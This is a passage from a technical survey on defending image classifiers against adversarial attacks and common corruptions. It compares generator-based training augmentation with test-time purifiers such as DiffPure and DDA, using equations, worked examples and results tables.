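The wide picture-fed generator produced by far the strongest attacks, but the classifier trained with it was the least robust of the four by a small margin. The classifier trained with the label-fed generator was the most robust, even though that generator holds only ten fixed patterns at any moment, one for each class. Wang and Yu concluded that step sizes and the number of updates matter more than the generator's architecture. Their results support this, since a picture-fed generator gave 44% in the main experiment and 33% here.

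Zhao and colleagues, unlike Wang and Yu, conclude that the generator's input matters. Their results conflict less than their conclusions do. In Zhao's tests, too, adding random numbers to the picture made little difference. The sign of the classifier's current gradient did help, but Wang and Yu never tried that input. The gradient gives the generator the first step of the attack, whereas a picture, a label and a random number contain no information about the classifier's current weaknesses. Computing the gradient requires an extra backward pass for every batch, and the classifier trained with the generator that received both gradient and picture had the lowest clean accuracy.

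### One autoencoder as attacker and as cleaner

An autoencoder is a network that compresses a picture into a short code and rebuilds the picture from it. Nguyen, Wang and Sinha (2017), in *A Learning and Masking Approach to Secure Learning*, used one autoencoder design for two opposite jobs. As an attacker, which they call the attack learning network (ALN), it turns a picture x into x′. As a cleaner, the defence learning network (DLN), it turns a possibly attacked picture x′ into D(x′). Write p(x) for the classifier's probabilities over all labels and e_y for the vector with a 1 at the correct label and 0 elsewhere. The losses are

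ALN: α · ‖x − x′‖₂ − ‖e_y − p(x′)‖₁

DLN: α · ‖x − D(x′)‖₂ + H(e_y, p(D(x′)))

H is the cross-entropy, which increases as the probability of the correct label falls. The first term in each loss keeps the output close to the original picture. The second term rewards the attacker for a wrong label and the cleaner for a right one, so the two losses differ by little more than the sign of that term.

The attacker cut a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 84.6% to 6.2% with an average ℓ2 change of 2.6. A one-step gradient attack cut it to 4.2%, but with a change of 10. Nguyen and colleagues never retrained the classifier on the attacker's images, so the ALN results show how well such a generator can fool a classifier, but not what training on its images would achieve.

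They trained the cleaner on pictures from two gradient-based attacks, not on the ALN's. On MNIST, it restored accuracy to 88.5% on pictures from a one-step attack on the original classifier. When they attacked the cleaner and classifier together, accuracy dropped to 13.8%. Repeatedly attacking and retraining the cleaner raised accuracy to 56.6% after five rounds, but each round added training data, and on CIFAR-10 the process became impractical within two rounds. A generator in training has the same problem as this cleaner, because it has learned to handle an earlier version of an opponent that has since changed.

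### Perturbation sets learned from examples

Sometimes a defender can photograph the perturbation but has no formula for it. A factory can take pictures of the same part in morning and evening light, for instance. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, showed how to turn such pairs into a generator:

1. Collect pairs of a clean picture x and a changed picture x̃ of the same object.
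2. Train an encoder that receives both pictures and returns a short code z for the difference between them.
3. Train a decoder g that receives x and z and rebuilds x̃. An extra loss term keeps the codes close to a Gaussian distribution, so that nearby codes have similar effects and there are few gaps between them.
4. Throw the encoder away and keep every picture that the decoder can make from a code of limited length.

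The result is a set of allowed versions of x:

S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖₂ ≤ ε }

This has the same form as the set S in adversarial training, with the norm on the code instead of on the pixels. A shadow that changes half of the pixels by a large amount can have a short code if shadows were common in the pairs. The defender can draw z at random and train on the resulting pictures, or search by gradient steps for the code that raises the classifier's loss most:

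min over θ of E [ max over ‖z‖₂ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(g(z, x)), y) ]

The pairs also preserve the label, since both pictures show the same object, at least as long as ε stays within the range of codes that real pairs produce. Wong and Kolter learned sets for spatial transformations, common corruptions and changes of lighting. They trained classifiers with measured and provable robustness to worst-case corruptions and lighting within these sets, and accuracy on ordinary test data also improved.

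The decoder is the weak point because any guarantee covers only the pictures it can produce. If it cannot reproduce a real shadow, the guarantee does not cover that shadow. The method also needs the pairs, which are easy to collect for a fixed camera on a production line, but nobody has clean originals for pictures from the open web.

### Image-to-image networks with altered weights

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues introduced DeepAugment in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2021). It uses a network that returns roughly the picture it receives, such as an autoencoder for image compression or a network that sharpens low-resolution pictures. Before each pass, DeepAugment damages the network at random, for example by setting some weights to zero or flipping the sign of some internal values. The output shows the same scene, but with smeared edges, strange colours or unnatural textures. The classifier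 trains on these pictures with their original labels. The method needs neither image pairs nor training against the classifier.

Only the choice of operations limits the strength of the distortion, and the only safeguard for the label is that the undamaged parts of the network still reproduce the scene. The method nevertheless works well on ImageNet. *DiffAug* (Sastry, Dumpala and Oore, 2023) reports 31.9% accuracy on ImageNet-C at level 5 for a ResNet-50 trained this way, compared with 17.9% for a plain one. The method helps much less on small images. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025), adding DeepAugment to AugMix raised accuracy from 86.6% to 88.7% on CIFAR-10-C, but only from 36.1% to 36.3% on TinyImageNet-C, the corrupted version of a 200-class set of small ImageNet images.

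Random damage takes no account of what the classifier finds difficult. Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021) changed this in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*, with a method called AdA. Let c_φ be an image-to-image network with weights φ. AdA searches by gradient steps for the change δ to those weights that makes the output hardest to classify:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ν of L(f_θ(c_φ+δ(x)), y) ]

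The norm measures the change in each layer relative to the size of that layer's weights, so ν = 0.1 would allow a change of up to 10% per layer. A small change to the weights can still ruin a picture, so AdA also measures the structural similarity between the output and the original and reduces δ if they differ too much. Calian and colleagues reported better results on CIFAR-10-C and some protection against small norm-limited attacks, which random damage is not designed to provide. The search needs several passes through both networks for every batch, which is the extra computation that Lee's generator was meant to avoid.

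### Denoising a training picture in one step

DiffAug, the method of Sastry and colleagues, takes its pictures from a diffusion model. For each training picture x₀:

1. Draw a diffusion time t at random, with every time up to the maximum equally likely.
2. Add the amount of Gaussian noise that belongs to t, which gives x_t.
3. Denoise once: x̂_t = x_t + σ²(t) · s(x_t, t)
4. Train the classifier to give x̂_t the label of x₀, with the loss −log p(y | x̂_t).

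σ(t) is the standard deviation of the noise, and s is the score, the direction in which the noisy picture becomes more probable. A network that predicts the noise also gives the score, because s = −ε_θ / σ(t). With the schedule of Ho and colleagues, step 3 gives √ᾱ_t · x̂₀, which is the one-step estimate of the clean picture at lower contrast. The diffusion model stays fixed and receives nothing from the classifier. In the main experiments it was trained only on ImageNet, so any gain there comes without extra pictures.

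These steps don't limit t, so some pictures start from almost pure noise. The denoised picture is an average over all the pictures that could have produced x_t. When there is little noise, those pictures are nearly identical and their average is sharp, but with a lot of noise they have little in common, and the average is a blur that may resemble another class. Sastry and colleagues show a dog that turns into something like a building. The results stay close to the original below about step 350 and are far from it above step 700.

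Sastry and colleagues argue that training on a picture of a building labelled "dog" does no harm, because wrong labels and poor pictures occur together. The average loss −log p is lowest when the classifier's probabilities match how often each label occurs among pictures that look similar. If one in ten sharp pictures of a cathedral were labelled "dog", the classifier would minimise its loss by assigning "cathedral" a probability of only 90% for any sharp cathedral, including one in a real photograph. If the wrong labels occur only on blurred pictures, the classifier can lower its confidence on those and stay confident on sharp ones.

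Many-step denoising would break this link. Because it invents sharp details under heavy noise, some training pictures would be crisp buildings with the label "dog". The classifier would have no visible sign of which labels were unreliable. A defender who wanted the sharper pictures would have to cap t or give less weight to pictures from heavy noise. Sastry and colleagues rejected many-step denoising on these grounds and did not train a classifier on its output, so this half of the argument remains a prediction.

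The other half fits their results. With DiffAug, ResNet-50 lost only 0.2 points of clean accuracy and gained 3 points on ImageNet-C at severity level 5. DeepAugment alone produces a far larger gain, but DiffAug added about 2 points on top of it, so the classifier does not simply learn the same thing from both.

### Restyling synthetic pictures

Siedel and colleagues (December 2025) start from pictures that a diffusion model generated from scratch. They note that all the leading entries for adversarial robustness on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, used generated training pictures, whereas the leading entries for corruption robustness used only fixed image operations. One obstacle is that synthetic pictures have good shapes but unconvincing textures, so Siedel and colleagues replace the textures.

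They take a million synthetic pictures, and in each batch about half of the pictures are synthetic (60% for TinyImageNet). Some of these, and some of the real ones, then receive the style of a painting drawn from a set of 1,000. An encoder turns the picture and the painting into feature channels c and s, and each channel of the picture takes on the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the painting's:

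AdaIN(c, s) = σ(s) · (c − μ(c)) / σ(c) + μ(s)

Suppose a channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in the picture, and a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3 in the painting. A value of 3, one standard deviation above the picture's mean, becomes 13, one standard deviation above the painting's. This preserves the pattern of high and low values across the picture, and so the shape of the object, but replaces the overall statistics that carry texture with the painting's. A weight α between 0 and 1 blends the restyled channels with the original ones, and a decoder turns the result back into a picture. For synthetic pictures, Siedel and colleagues draw α at random between 0.1 and 1, because strong styles raised robustness but lowered clean accuracy.

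They tested each ingredient separately, along with TrivialAugment, a method that applies randomly chosen ordinary image operations.

| Added to ordinary training | CIFAR-100-C | TinyImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.8% | 24.6% |
| Synthetic pictures | 52.0% | 33.7% |
| Restyling | 62.3% | 34.8% |
| TrivialAugment | 65.9% | 39.4% |
| Synthetic pictures and TrivialAugment | 67.1% | 45.6% |
| Restyling and TrivialAugment | 70.1% | 44.4% |
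| All three | 71.6% | 48.0% |

TrivialAugment, which uses no generator, is the most useful single ingredient on both datasets. On CIFAR-100-C, synthetic pictures add only 1.5 points to the other two ingredients. They matter more on TinyImageNet-C, but there they came from a diffusion model trained on all of ImageNet, from which TinyImageNet takes its 200 classes, so part of the gain probably comes from the extra data. Synthetic pictures alone also raised clean accuracy by 11 points on TinyImageNet and by 3 on CIFAR-100, which is consistent with this explanation.

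After 600 passes through the data, with noise and random erasing added for the two CIFAR sets, the method reached 93.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and 74.9% on CIFAR-100-C. Its accuracy on TinyImageNet-C is 50.86% in the abstract but 50.15% in the results table. The previous leader, NoisyMix, uses only fixed operations and scored 92.8%, 72.8% and 41.3% after equally long training. The new method's lead is slight on CIFAR-10-C and large only on TinyImageNet-C, where the generator had seen more data. None of these tests used full-sized ImageNet pictures.

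The experiments also contradict the common rule of choosing the generator with the most realistic output. The usual measure of realism is the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the feature statistics of generated and real pictures. A lower distance indicates greater realism. On CIFAR-100, the best results came with 40% to 50% of the synthetic pictures restyled, although this raised the distance from 3.3 to between 9.6 and 13.1.

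In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) still describe data augmentation as a dominant direction for corruption robustness, but their method generates no images. It selects internal features that change little under corruption and varies them. Applied to a classifier trained with AugMix, it lowered the mean corruption error from 72.8% to 68.1% of AlexNet's. Clean accuracy fell from 76.2% to 74.9%, but this loss disappeared when they used an ensemble.

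### How generators fail, and how to notice

A generator that trains against the classifier can fall behind it. Bauer and Bindschaedler (2021), in *Generative Models for Security*, explain that two competing networks have to learn at a similar pace, because once one is far ahead, the gradient fades and the other stops improving. Wang and Yu saw their classifiers overpower the generator. Training seemed to have settled, but a few more updates to the generator alone made it stronger. A good test for this problem is to freeze the classifier, keep training the generator and check whether the loss rises. Wang and Yu gave the generator five gradient steps on each batch for every classifier step. They also penalized the classifier for leaving the generator with a steep gradient, because otherwise the two networks can zigzag, undoing each other's progress.

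Training with a weak generator also leaves the classifier more vulnerable to iterated attacks than to one-step attacks. Wang and Yu's CIFAR-10 classifier kept 72.8% accuracy under a one-step attack and 44.3% under ten steps, a gap of 28.5 points, compared with 6.5 points for the adversarially trained classifier. Zhao and colleagues found the reason when they scaled up the different perturbations on a test picture. The size at which the generator's perturbation changed the label was between the smaller size needed by the iterated attack and the larger size needed by the one-step attack.

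The generator can also collapse, producing the same few successful outputs again and again. Zhao and colleagues suspected this when longer training raised accuracy under one-step attacks but slightly lowered it under iterated ones. They hypothesize that the generator kept to a single direction, the classifier learned to ignore it, and the remaining gradient was too weak to move the generator elsewhere. They trained with two generators at once to get more variety, and Rusak and colleagues used restarts and stored noise for a similar purpose. Wang and Yu's label-fed generator has only ten patterns at a time, which suggests that having few at once need not be a problem. It probably matters more that the patterns keep changing, so it is worth saving the generator's output for a fixed set of images at intervals and comparing the copies.

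If the generator changes the true class, the classifier learns from false labels. The symptoms are lower clean accuracy and, often earlier, lower confidence on sharp, clean pictures. Zhao's classifiers instead scored over 90% on the training pictures and about 70% on test pictures, which looks more like overfitting than false labels. Zhao could not explain the gap. The most reliable check is to have a person label a few hundred generated pictures, sorted by strength, without knowing the originals. If mistakes turn up among the sharp ones, the limit on strength is too loose.

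The last failure is a generator that imitates the test corruptions, which raises the score instead of lowering it. A perturbation set learned from pairs of clean and blurred pictures is likely to do this if the test consists of blur. Siedel and colleagues left out every type of noise that occurs in their test sets. They also tested on the dissimilar corruptions of Mintun and colleagues, where their best classifiers scored 88.4% on CIFAR-10 and 64.3% on CIFAR-100. These scores are 5 and 11 points below those on the standard benchmark, but both are about 18 points above those from ordinary training.

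They found a subtler version of the problem in their own tuning. They had set aside a fifth of the training pictures as validation pictures for choosing how much synthetic data to use, but the diffusion model had also trained on that fifth. Its output therefore resembled the validation pictures more than it would resemble new ones, which made synthetic data look more useful than it was. A defender who tunes a generator's settings needs validation pictures that the generator has never trained on.

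## Building a purifier that cleans inputs before classification

Networks that redraw pictures can also run at test time, before the classifier, but their mistakes do more harm then. A generator used during training can spoil some pictures without much effect, because the classifier learns from the average over many. A purifier processes each test picture once, and the classifier can't use anything the purifier erases. Building a purifier requires choosing the network, its training data, and how much of each picture it may replace.

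### Autoencoders trained against attacks

The simplest purifier is a denoising autoencoder. The builder adds Gaussian noise ε to clean pictures and trains the network g_φ to return the originals:

min over φ of E [ ‖g_φ(x + ε) − x‖₂² ]

The autoencoder's bottleneck, the narrow layer that holds its short code, has to keep patterns that recur across many pictures. This helps remove random noise, which does not recur. Adversarial perturbations are harder to remove because the autoencoder never saw them in training, and because a small remainder can change the classifier's label while hardly affecting the squared error.

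Li, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders*, therefore trained the autoencoder on attacks. They took a finished classifier, froze its parameters θ and changed only the purifier's parameters φ:

min over φ of E [ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(g_φ(x + δ)), y) + λ · D(g_φ(x), x) ]

The inner maximum is the same search as in adversarial training, except that its gradient passes through both the purifier and the classifier. Each attack therefore exploits the purifier's current weaknesses. The second term penalizes the purifier for changing clean pictures, because training on attacks alone can reduce clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues set λ to 1 and computed attacks of up to 8/255 in ten gradient steps.

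Repeating the attack throughout training is essential. HGD, an earlier denoiser trained on attacks without this repetition, kept 1.3% accuracy on MNIST against an attacker who knew the whole system, while the new purifier kept 94.8%. Nguyen and colleagues' cleaner failed in a similar way.

The main attraction is reuse. Adversarial training typically multiplies the training time by 10 to 30, and the defender pays that price again for every classifier. Li and colleagues report that a purifier trained with one classifier also protected others with different architectures. To improve this, they trained one purifier with k classifiers at once:

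min over φ of Σᵢ E [ max over δ in S of L(f_i(g_φ(x + δ)), y) + λ · D(g_φ(x), x) ], for i = 1 to k

With a single classifier, the purifier could learn to produce patterns that only that classifier labels correctly. On MNIST, where λ was 0, the loss did not require the output to look like a digit. Summing the loss over several classifiers makes such patterns less useful. The tests covered only MNIST and CIFAR-10, with a single training run for each result.

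The bottleneck also blurs more complex pictures, which causes the classifier to make errors even without an attack. Li and colleagues switched to a U-net, an autoencoder with extra connections from each encoder layer to the matching decoder layer, so fine detail can bypass the bottleneck. Perturbations can bypass it too, so a U-net depends more on its training to filter out attacks.

### Defense-GAN: searching for the nearest generated picture

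A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of a generator G, which turns a short code z into a picture, and a second network that learns to tell generated pictures from real ones. The two train against each other until the generated pictures are hard to distinguish from real ones. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, trained a GAN on clean pictures only and then used it as a filter. For an input x, the purifier looks for the code

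z* = argmin over z of ‖G(z) − x‖₂²

and the classifier receives G(z*) instead of x. The search works as follows:

1. Draw R random codes.
2. From each code, take L gradient steps that reduce the distance between G(z) and x.
3. Keep the code with the smallest final distance.
4. Classify the picture generated from that code.

The restarts are necessary because the distance has many local minima. A search that starts among the codes for sevens might settle on the closest seven even though the input is a one. Li and colleagues tested the method with 10 restarts of 200 steps each, or 2,000 gradient steps for one small image. MagNet, an earlier purifier, passed the input through an autoencoder only once.

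The search removes only the part of a perturbation that the generator G cannot produce. For example, suppose pictures have two pixels, and G can only produce pictures in which both are equal. If an attacker changes a clean picture from (0.6, 0.6) to (0.65, 0.55), the nearest picture G can produce is (0.6, 0.6), so the search removes the whole perturbation. If the attacker changes it to (0.65, 0.65) instead, G can reproduce the changed picture exactly, so the whole perturbation remains.

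If the clean picture is (0.6, 0.4), which G cannot produce, the purifier returns (0.5, 0.5). This erases the difference between the two pixels, so the classifier can no longer distinguish classes that depend on it. Samangouei and colleagues cite a theorem that the average distance between real pictures and their nearest generated ones shrinks to zero if the networks have enough capacity and training converges to the true distribution. Real GANs fall short of this. In tests by Li and colleagues, Defense-GAN reduced clean accuracy on MNIST from 99.6% to 92.2%, even though handwritten digits are about the easiest pictures to generate. GANs can also collapse and leave out whole kinds of pictures.

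Retraining the classifier on reconstructed pictures could in principle make up for some of this loss. Samangouei and colleagues tried it and found that it barely changed accuracy under attacks computed on a substitute network.

A generator that copies everything in its input doesn't protect the classifier either. Nie and colleagues compared purifiers for a classifier that detects eyeglasses in photographs of faces. An autoencoder kept clean accuracy at 99.4% but gave no protection against an adaptive attack. With a GAN-based purifier, clean accuracy was 94.0%, and the classifier labeled 75% of the attacked faces correctly.

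### Diffusion purification step by step

Diffusion purification avoids the search for a code. Nie and colleagues call their version DiffPure. It has four steps:

1. Choose a diffusion time t*, the same for all inputs.
2. Draw Gaussian noise ε and compute x(t*) = √ᾱ · x + √(1 − ᾱ) · ε, with the value of ᾱ that belongs to t*.
3. Denoise from t* back to 0 in small steps, with a little fresh noise at each.
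4. Classify the result.

Nie and colleagues write the diffusion time as a fraction of the full schedule, so t* = 0.15 corresponds to step 150 of 1,000. They use steps of 0.001, so each picture takes 150 evaluations of the network. Steps ten times smaller hardly changed robust accuracy. They did no training themselves and used published diffusion models. The ImageNet model generates pictures without a class label, so it can be used without guessing what the input shows.

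The choice of t* matters most. The table applies the equation in step 2 at two diffusion times, using the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues and pixel values from −1 to 1. Suppose a bright bicycle spoke differs from the dark road behind it by 1.0, and an attacker shifts each value by 8/255 of the full range, or 0.063 on this scale.

| | t* = 0.1 | t* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| ᾱ | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Weight on the picture, √ᾱ | 0.95 | 0.44 |
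| Noise in one pixel, √(1 − ᾱ) | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| Remaining contrast of the spoke | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Remaining adversarial shift | 0.059 | 0.028 |
| Noise averaged over 4 pixels | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| Noise averaged over 400 pixels | 0.016 | 0.045 |

At t* = 0.1, the noise in one pixel is about five times the adversarial shift, but a four-pixel piece of spoke is still clearly visible because its contrast is six times the averaged noise. At t* = 0.4, the noise is 32 times the shift, and the same piece of spoke is practically lost, with a contrast of 0.44 against averaged noise of 0.45. A 400-pixel region with the same contrast, such as part of the frame, still has a contrast ten times the averaged noise. The denoiser can therefore restore the frame from the noisy image, but it has to generate the spoke with almost no evidence from the image.

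Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and attacked pictures become harder to tell apart as the noise increases, but they do not show how fast this happens for a particular attack. If an attacker shifts all 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture by 0.063, the perturbation has a norm of about 24. At t* = 0.4, the norm falls to about 10.7, while the noise along any single direction has a standard deviation of 0.9. A detector given the exact pattern could still find it at about twelve standard deviations. The noise hides the shift in each pixel but not the pattern as a whole, so purification also relies on the denoiser not responding to the pattern.

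A second theorem gives an upper bound on the distance between the purified picture and the clean original. Two of the bound's three terms grow with t*, which is the argument for keeping t* small. The third is the full norm of the attacker's perturbation, so the bound is never smaller than that norm and cannot be used to show that purification moves a picture closer to the original.

In the experiments, clean accuracy fell steadily as t* rose, while robust accuracy rose at first and then fell. On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues used t* = 0.075 for attacks with an ℓ2 norm of 0.5 and t* = 0.1 for attacks with an ℓ∞ norm of 8/255. They used t* = 0.15 for an attack that bends the picture instead of changing its colours. Raising t* from 0.075 to 0.1 reduced clean accuracy from 91.0% to 89.0%. On ImageNet, with t* = 0.15, a ResNet-50 classified 67.8% of clean pictures correctly, about nine percentage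 points fewer than without the purifier.

The right t* also depends on what separates the classes. For photographs of faces under attacks of 16/255, t* between 0.4 and 0.5 worked best, far above the values for CIFAR-10. Within that range, the extra noise lowered clean accuracy by 0.1 points for detecting eyeglasses but by 2.2 points for detecting smiles, probably because a smile depends on finer detail. A builder therefore cannot copy t* from another dataset, even for the same attack.

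Nie and colleagues also warn that diffusion models are sensitive to image colours and that DiffPure cannot defend against corruptions that change them.

### Guiding the denoiser with the input

Many common corruptions take more noise to remove than attacks do, which makes the choice of t* harder. When Gao and colleagues applied DiffPure at step 150 to ImageNet-C, a ResNet-50 did slightly worse than with no purifier. Their own method, diffusion-driven adaptation (DDA), keeps the denoised picture close to the coarse structure of the input. Write φ_D for a filter that shrinks a picture by a factor D and enlarges it again, which removes fine detail. After adding noise up to step N, DDA repeats three operations for t = N, N − 1, …, 1:

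1. Take an ordinary denoising step, which gives a proposal x̂ₜ₋₁.
2. Compute the one-step estimate x̂₀ of the clean picture from xₜ.
3. Correct the proposal: xₜ₋₁ = x̂ₜ₋₁ − w · ∇ₓₜ ‖φ_D(x₀) − φ_D(x̂₀)‖₂

Here x₀ is the original input and w sets the strength of the correction. DDA compares the input with the estimate x̂₀ rather than with xₜ because xₜ still contains noise, and matching it to the input would interfere with the denoising.

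Suppose the filter replaces each 4 × 4 block of pixels with its average. Sensor noise that raises some pixels by 0.1 and lowers others by the same amount cancels out within a block, so the guidance doesn't preserve it and the denoiser can remove it. A tyre that fills many blocks passes through the filter, so the guidance preserves it. But fog that brightens an entire block by 0.3 also passes through, and the guidance pulls the result back towards the fog. By this reasoning, DDA should help much more against noise than against fog.

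Even with guidance, the denoiser sometimes makes a picture harder to recognise. DDA therefore classifies the picture both before and after purification and averages the two sets of probabilities:

label = argmax over c of ½ · (p_c(before) + p_c(after))

Suppose the classifier gives a snowy picture a probability of 0.45 for "fountain" and 0.40 for "bicycle", and gives the purified version 0.10 and 0.70. The averages are 0.275 and 0.55, so the label is "bicycle". Averaging would also usually keep the right label if purification damaged a picture that the classifier had recognised with 90% confidence. The more confident prediction has more influence on the average, without any extra setting.

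The same rule is dangerous under attack, because classifiers often make very confident errors on attacked pictures. If the classifier gives the attacked original 0.99 for "toaster" and the purified version 0.80 for "bicycle", the averaged prediction is still "toaster", with at least 0.495 against about 0.40. A defender who expects attacks should leave the original picture out of the average.

### Adjusting the noise, the training data and the number of steps

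DiffPure adds the same amount of noise to every picture, including unaltered ones. SSNI (2025) sets the diffusion time, and so the amount of noise, separately for each picture. It uses the length of a diffusion model's score for the picture, which indicates how far the picture is from typical clean ones, to add less noise to clean-looking pictures and more to suspicious ones.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, tested several purifiers on pictures that an undefended ResNet-50 had classified correctly. The classifier was still right on 97.8% of clean pictures after purification with SSNI and 95.2% with DiffPure. However, SSNI was easier to fool in the attack they designed. This is a plausible drawback of the method, since an attacker who makes a picture's score look clean also reduces the noise SSNI adds to it.

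ADBM (2025) trains the diffusion model to turn noisy attacked pictures into the clean originals. DiffPure uses an ordinary diffusion model, which is trained only on clean pictures with added noise. When it purifies an attacked picture, the noisy version it starts from still contains part of the perturbation (95% of each shift at t* = 0.1). ADBM's model learns to remove this remainder too. However, its training requires attacked pictures, so the purifier is no longer independent of the attack, which was one of DiffPure's advantages.

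*DBLP* (2025) and *NADD* (2026) are among the purifiers that use distillation to reduce the number of denoising steps. A new network learns to do in one or a few passes what a diffusion model does in many. Stopping the original model after one step would also be fast, but the result is blurred under heavy noise, whereas a distilled network can learn to produce a sharp picture directly. Sharp details may be invented, so the builder should compare clean accuracy as well as appearance.

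*AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a different kind of network, a masked autoencoder, which divides a picture into patches, hides some of them and reconstructs the hidden ones from the rest. Attention, a table of weights, determines how much each visible patch contributes to a reconstruction. When the network reconstructs a hidden patch of wheel in a clean picture, most of the weight goes to similar patches. An attack that leaves the picture looking the same to a person moves much of that weight to distant, unrelated patches and makes the reconstruction visibly worse.

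AMRM-Pure optimises the input's pixels to reduce this disturbance of the attention weights. A defender cannot measure the disturbance directly without the clean picture. But Dou and colleagues prove that the reconstruction error for attacked pictures is at least half the error for clean ones, plus a term that grows with the squared change in attention, minus a constant. A low reconstruction error, which the defender can compute from the input alone, therefore rules out a large disturbance, subject to the constants in the bound.

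The optimisation resembles Defense-GAN's search, but it adjusts the image itself rather than a generator's input code, so the result isn't limited to images a generator can produce. Dou and colleagues built one version on a masked autoencoder and another on MaskDiT, a diffusion model that also reconstructs masked patches. They then fine-tuned both with the classifier's loss, which improved clean and robust accuracy but again made the purifier dependent on a classifier.

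### What purification does to a perturbation

Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, measured the distances between purified pictures and their clean originals and found that the two are far apart. This contradicts the usual explanation that a purifier projects an attacked picture onto the set of natural pictures, close to the clean original. Nie and colleagues describe their purified pictures as matching the clean ones.

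Purification moved attacked CIFAR-10 pictures further from the clean originals. With an ℓ∞ attack budget of 8/255, the average ℓ2 distance from the originals rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 afterwards. Structural similarity, which is closer to human perception and equals 1 for identical pictures, fell from 0.965 to 0.796. The noise added during purification explains only part of the change, because denoising without it still increased the distance to 2.81. The same thing happened on ImageNet, with other attacks and with harmless random perturbations.

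Purified pictures as a group became statistically more similar to clean ones. But across different purifiers and diffusion times, greater similarity did not consistently go with greater robustness, so producing realistic pictures is evidently not enough for robustness.

Yuezhang and Wei separate the effect of the input from the effect of the purifier's own noise. When they purified one picture repeatedly with different noise, the changes had an average correlation of only 0.22. When they fixed the noise and purified slightly different versions of the picture, the correlation was 0.93. By their measure, the purifier's noise affected the output about 170 times as much as the differences between the inputs did.

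With the noise held fixed, the purifier also moved its inputs closer together: their average distance from their common centre fell from 1.00 to 0.24. It thus moves a clean picture and its attacked version to nearly the same new place. If that place is well inside the correct class, the classifier gives both the same label, even if neither has returned to the original picture.

This contraction mainly shrinks changes that make a picture less natural. According to Yuezhang and Wei, changes that turn one natural picture into another largely remain, just as the toy generator kept the shift from (0.6, 0.6) to (0.65, 0.65). Part of the measured robustness also comes from the random noise, which makes effective attacks harder to compute but doesn't make the classifier more tolerant of altered inputs.

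Using a different method, the 2026 study by Wang and colleagues reaches a similar conclusion, that purifiers seldom reverse a perturbation and more often smooth or redirect it. They added each of five random patterns of strength 16/255 to a picture and averaged the purifier's output over ten runs. They then compared each average with the purified original, one colour value at a time. If the output moved by no more than 2/255, they counted the perturbation as removed there. If it moved in the same direction for all five patterns, whether the added value was positive or negative, they called the location smooth. Relatively few locations met the first criterion, and many met the second.

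This evidence is weaker than the distance measurements, partly because the patterns were random and a computed attack may behave differently. With diffusion purifiers, some of the smooth area may also be sampling noise. All five comparisons use the same purified original, so if its average over ten runs happens to be too bright at some location, all five outputs will seem darker there. If the outputs varied only by chance, all five differences would have the same sign at one location in three, though fewer locations would also exceed the threshold. This problem does not affect JPEG compression or simple blur filters because they return the same output every time.

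Wang and colleagues also compared what purifiers do to clean pictures. Blur filters and JPEG compression changed the pixels only slightly, while diffusion purifiers made larger, structured changes. But the classifier was right on 95.2% of clean pictures after DiffPure, compared with 89.4% after strong JPEG compression and 87.0% after a blur filter. Replacing detail with other plausible detail reduced accuracy less than removing it did, so a small pixel distance is a poor guide for choosing a purifier.

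### Signs of a bad setting

Low clean accuracy is the easiest symptom to measure. The builder should plot clean accuracy against t*, starting from zero, and check each class separately, because classes that depend on small features lose accuracy first. If accuracy is already low at a small t*, the noise is probably not the cause. The generative model may not have been trained on images like the inputs, or the resizing between the purifier and the classifier may be removing detail.

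A random purifier can also make the classifier label the same picture differently from run to run. One way to measure this is to purify each of a few hundred clean pictures ten times and count how often each picture's most common label comes up. The labels should stay the same even though the purified pictures will always differ. If the labels change, the noise has erased information that the classifier needs, and the denoiser is filling it in differently each time. Fixing the random seed makes the labels repeatable but no more reliable, since another seed would have produced another label. Averaging the classifier's probabilities over several runs helps, but every extra run takes as long as the first.

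A purifier may alter fine detail without affecting classification accuracy. A bicycle with the wrong number of spokes is still a bicycle, but changing a digit on a road sign changes its meaning. To find such changes, it helps to compare clean pictures side by side with their purified versions, checking text, faces, thin lines and colours. The changes matter most when people or other programs use the purified picture after classification. Keeping the original file for those later uses avoids the problem.

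When the purifier adds too little noise, clean accuracy is high, labels are stable and the pictures look right. The autoencoder similarly scored 99.4% on clean faces but failed completely under attack. The only way to detect that the noise is too low is to attack the purifier and classifier together while tuning t*.

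## Comparing the two on blur, weather and sensor noise

Common corruptions are the same whatever the defence, so a fixed set of pictures can test both approaches. A fair comparison also needs the same classifier architecture and the same measure. Sastry and colleagues come closest to this, testing differently trained ResNet-50 classifiers on ImageNet-C at severity 5, each with and without DDA, the purifier that denoises a picture while preserving its coarse structure.

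### Training, cleaning and both together

"Averaged DDA" in the table is the version that averages the classifier's probabilities before and after cleaning. DeepAugment is the training method that uses a randomly damaged image network, and AugMix is the one that uses blended image transformations.

| Defence (ResNet-50) | ImageNet-C, severity 5 | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.87% | 76.15% |
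| DDA | 28.35% | 58.09% |
| Averaged DDA | 30.62% | 74.38% |
| Training with DeepAugment and AugMix | 39.52% | 75.81% |
| The same training and averaged DDA | 44.81% | 74.41% |
| The same training, DiffAug and averaged DDA | 46.35% | 74.64% |

Without averaging, DDA gains 10 points on corrupted pictures and loses 18 on clean ones. Averaging cuts the loss on clean pictures to less than two points. Training on generated noise gains 21.65 points on corrupted pictures and loses only 0.34 on clean ones. The augmented classifier also trained for longer than the usual 90 passes through the data, which may account for a little of its lead.

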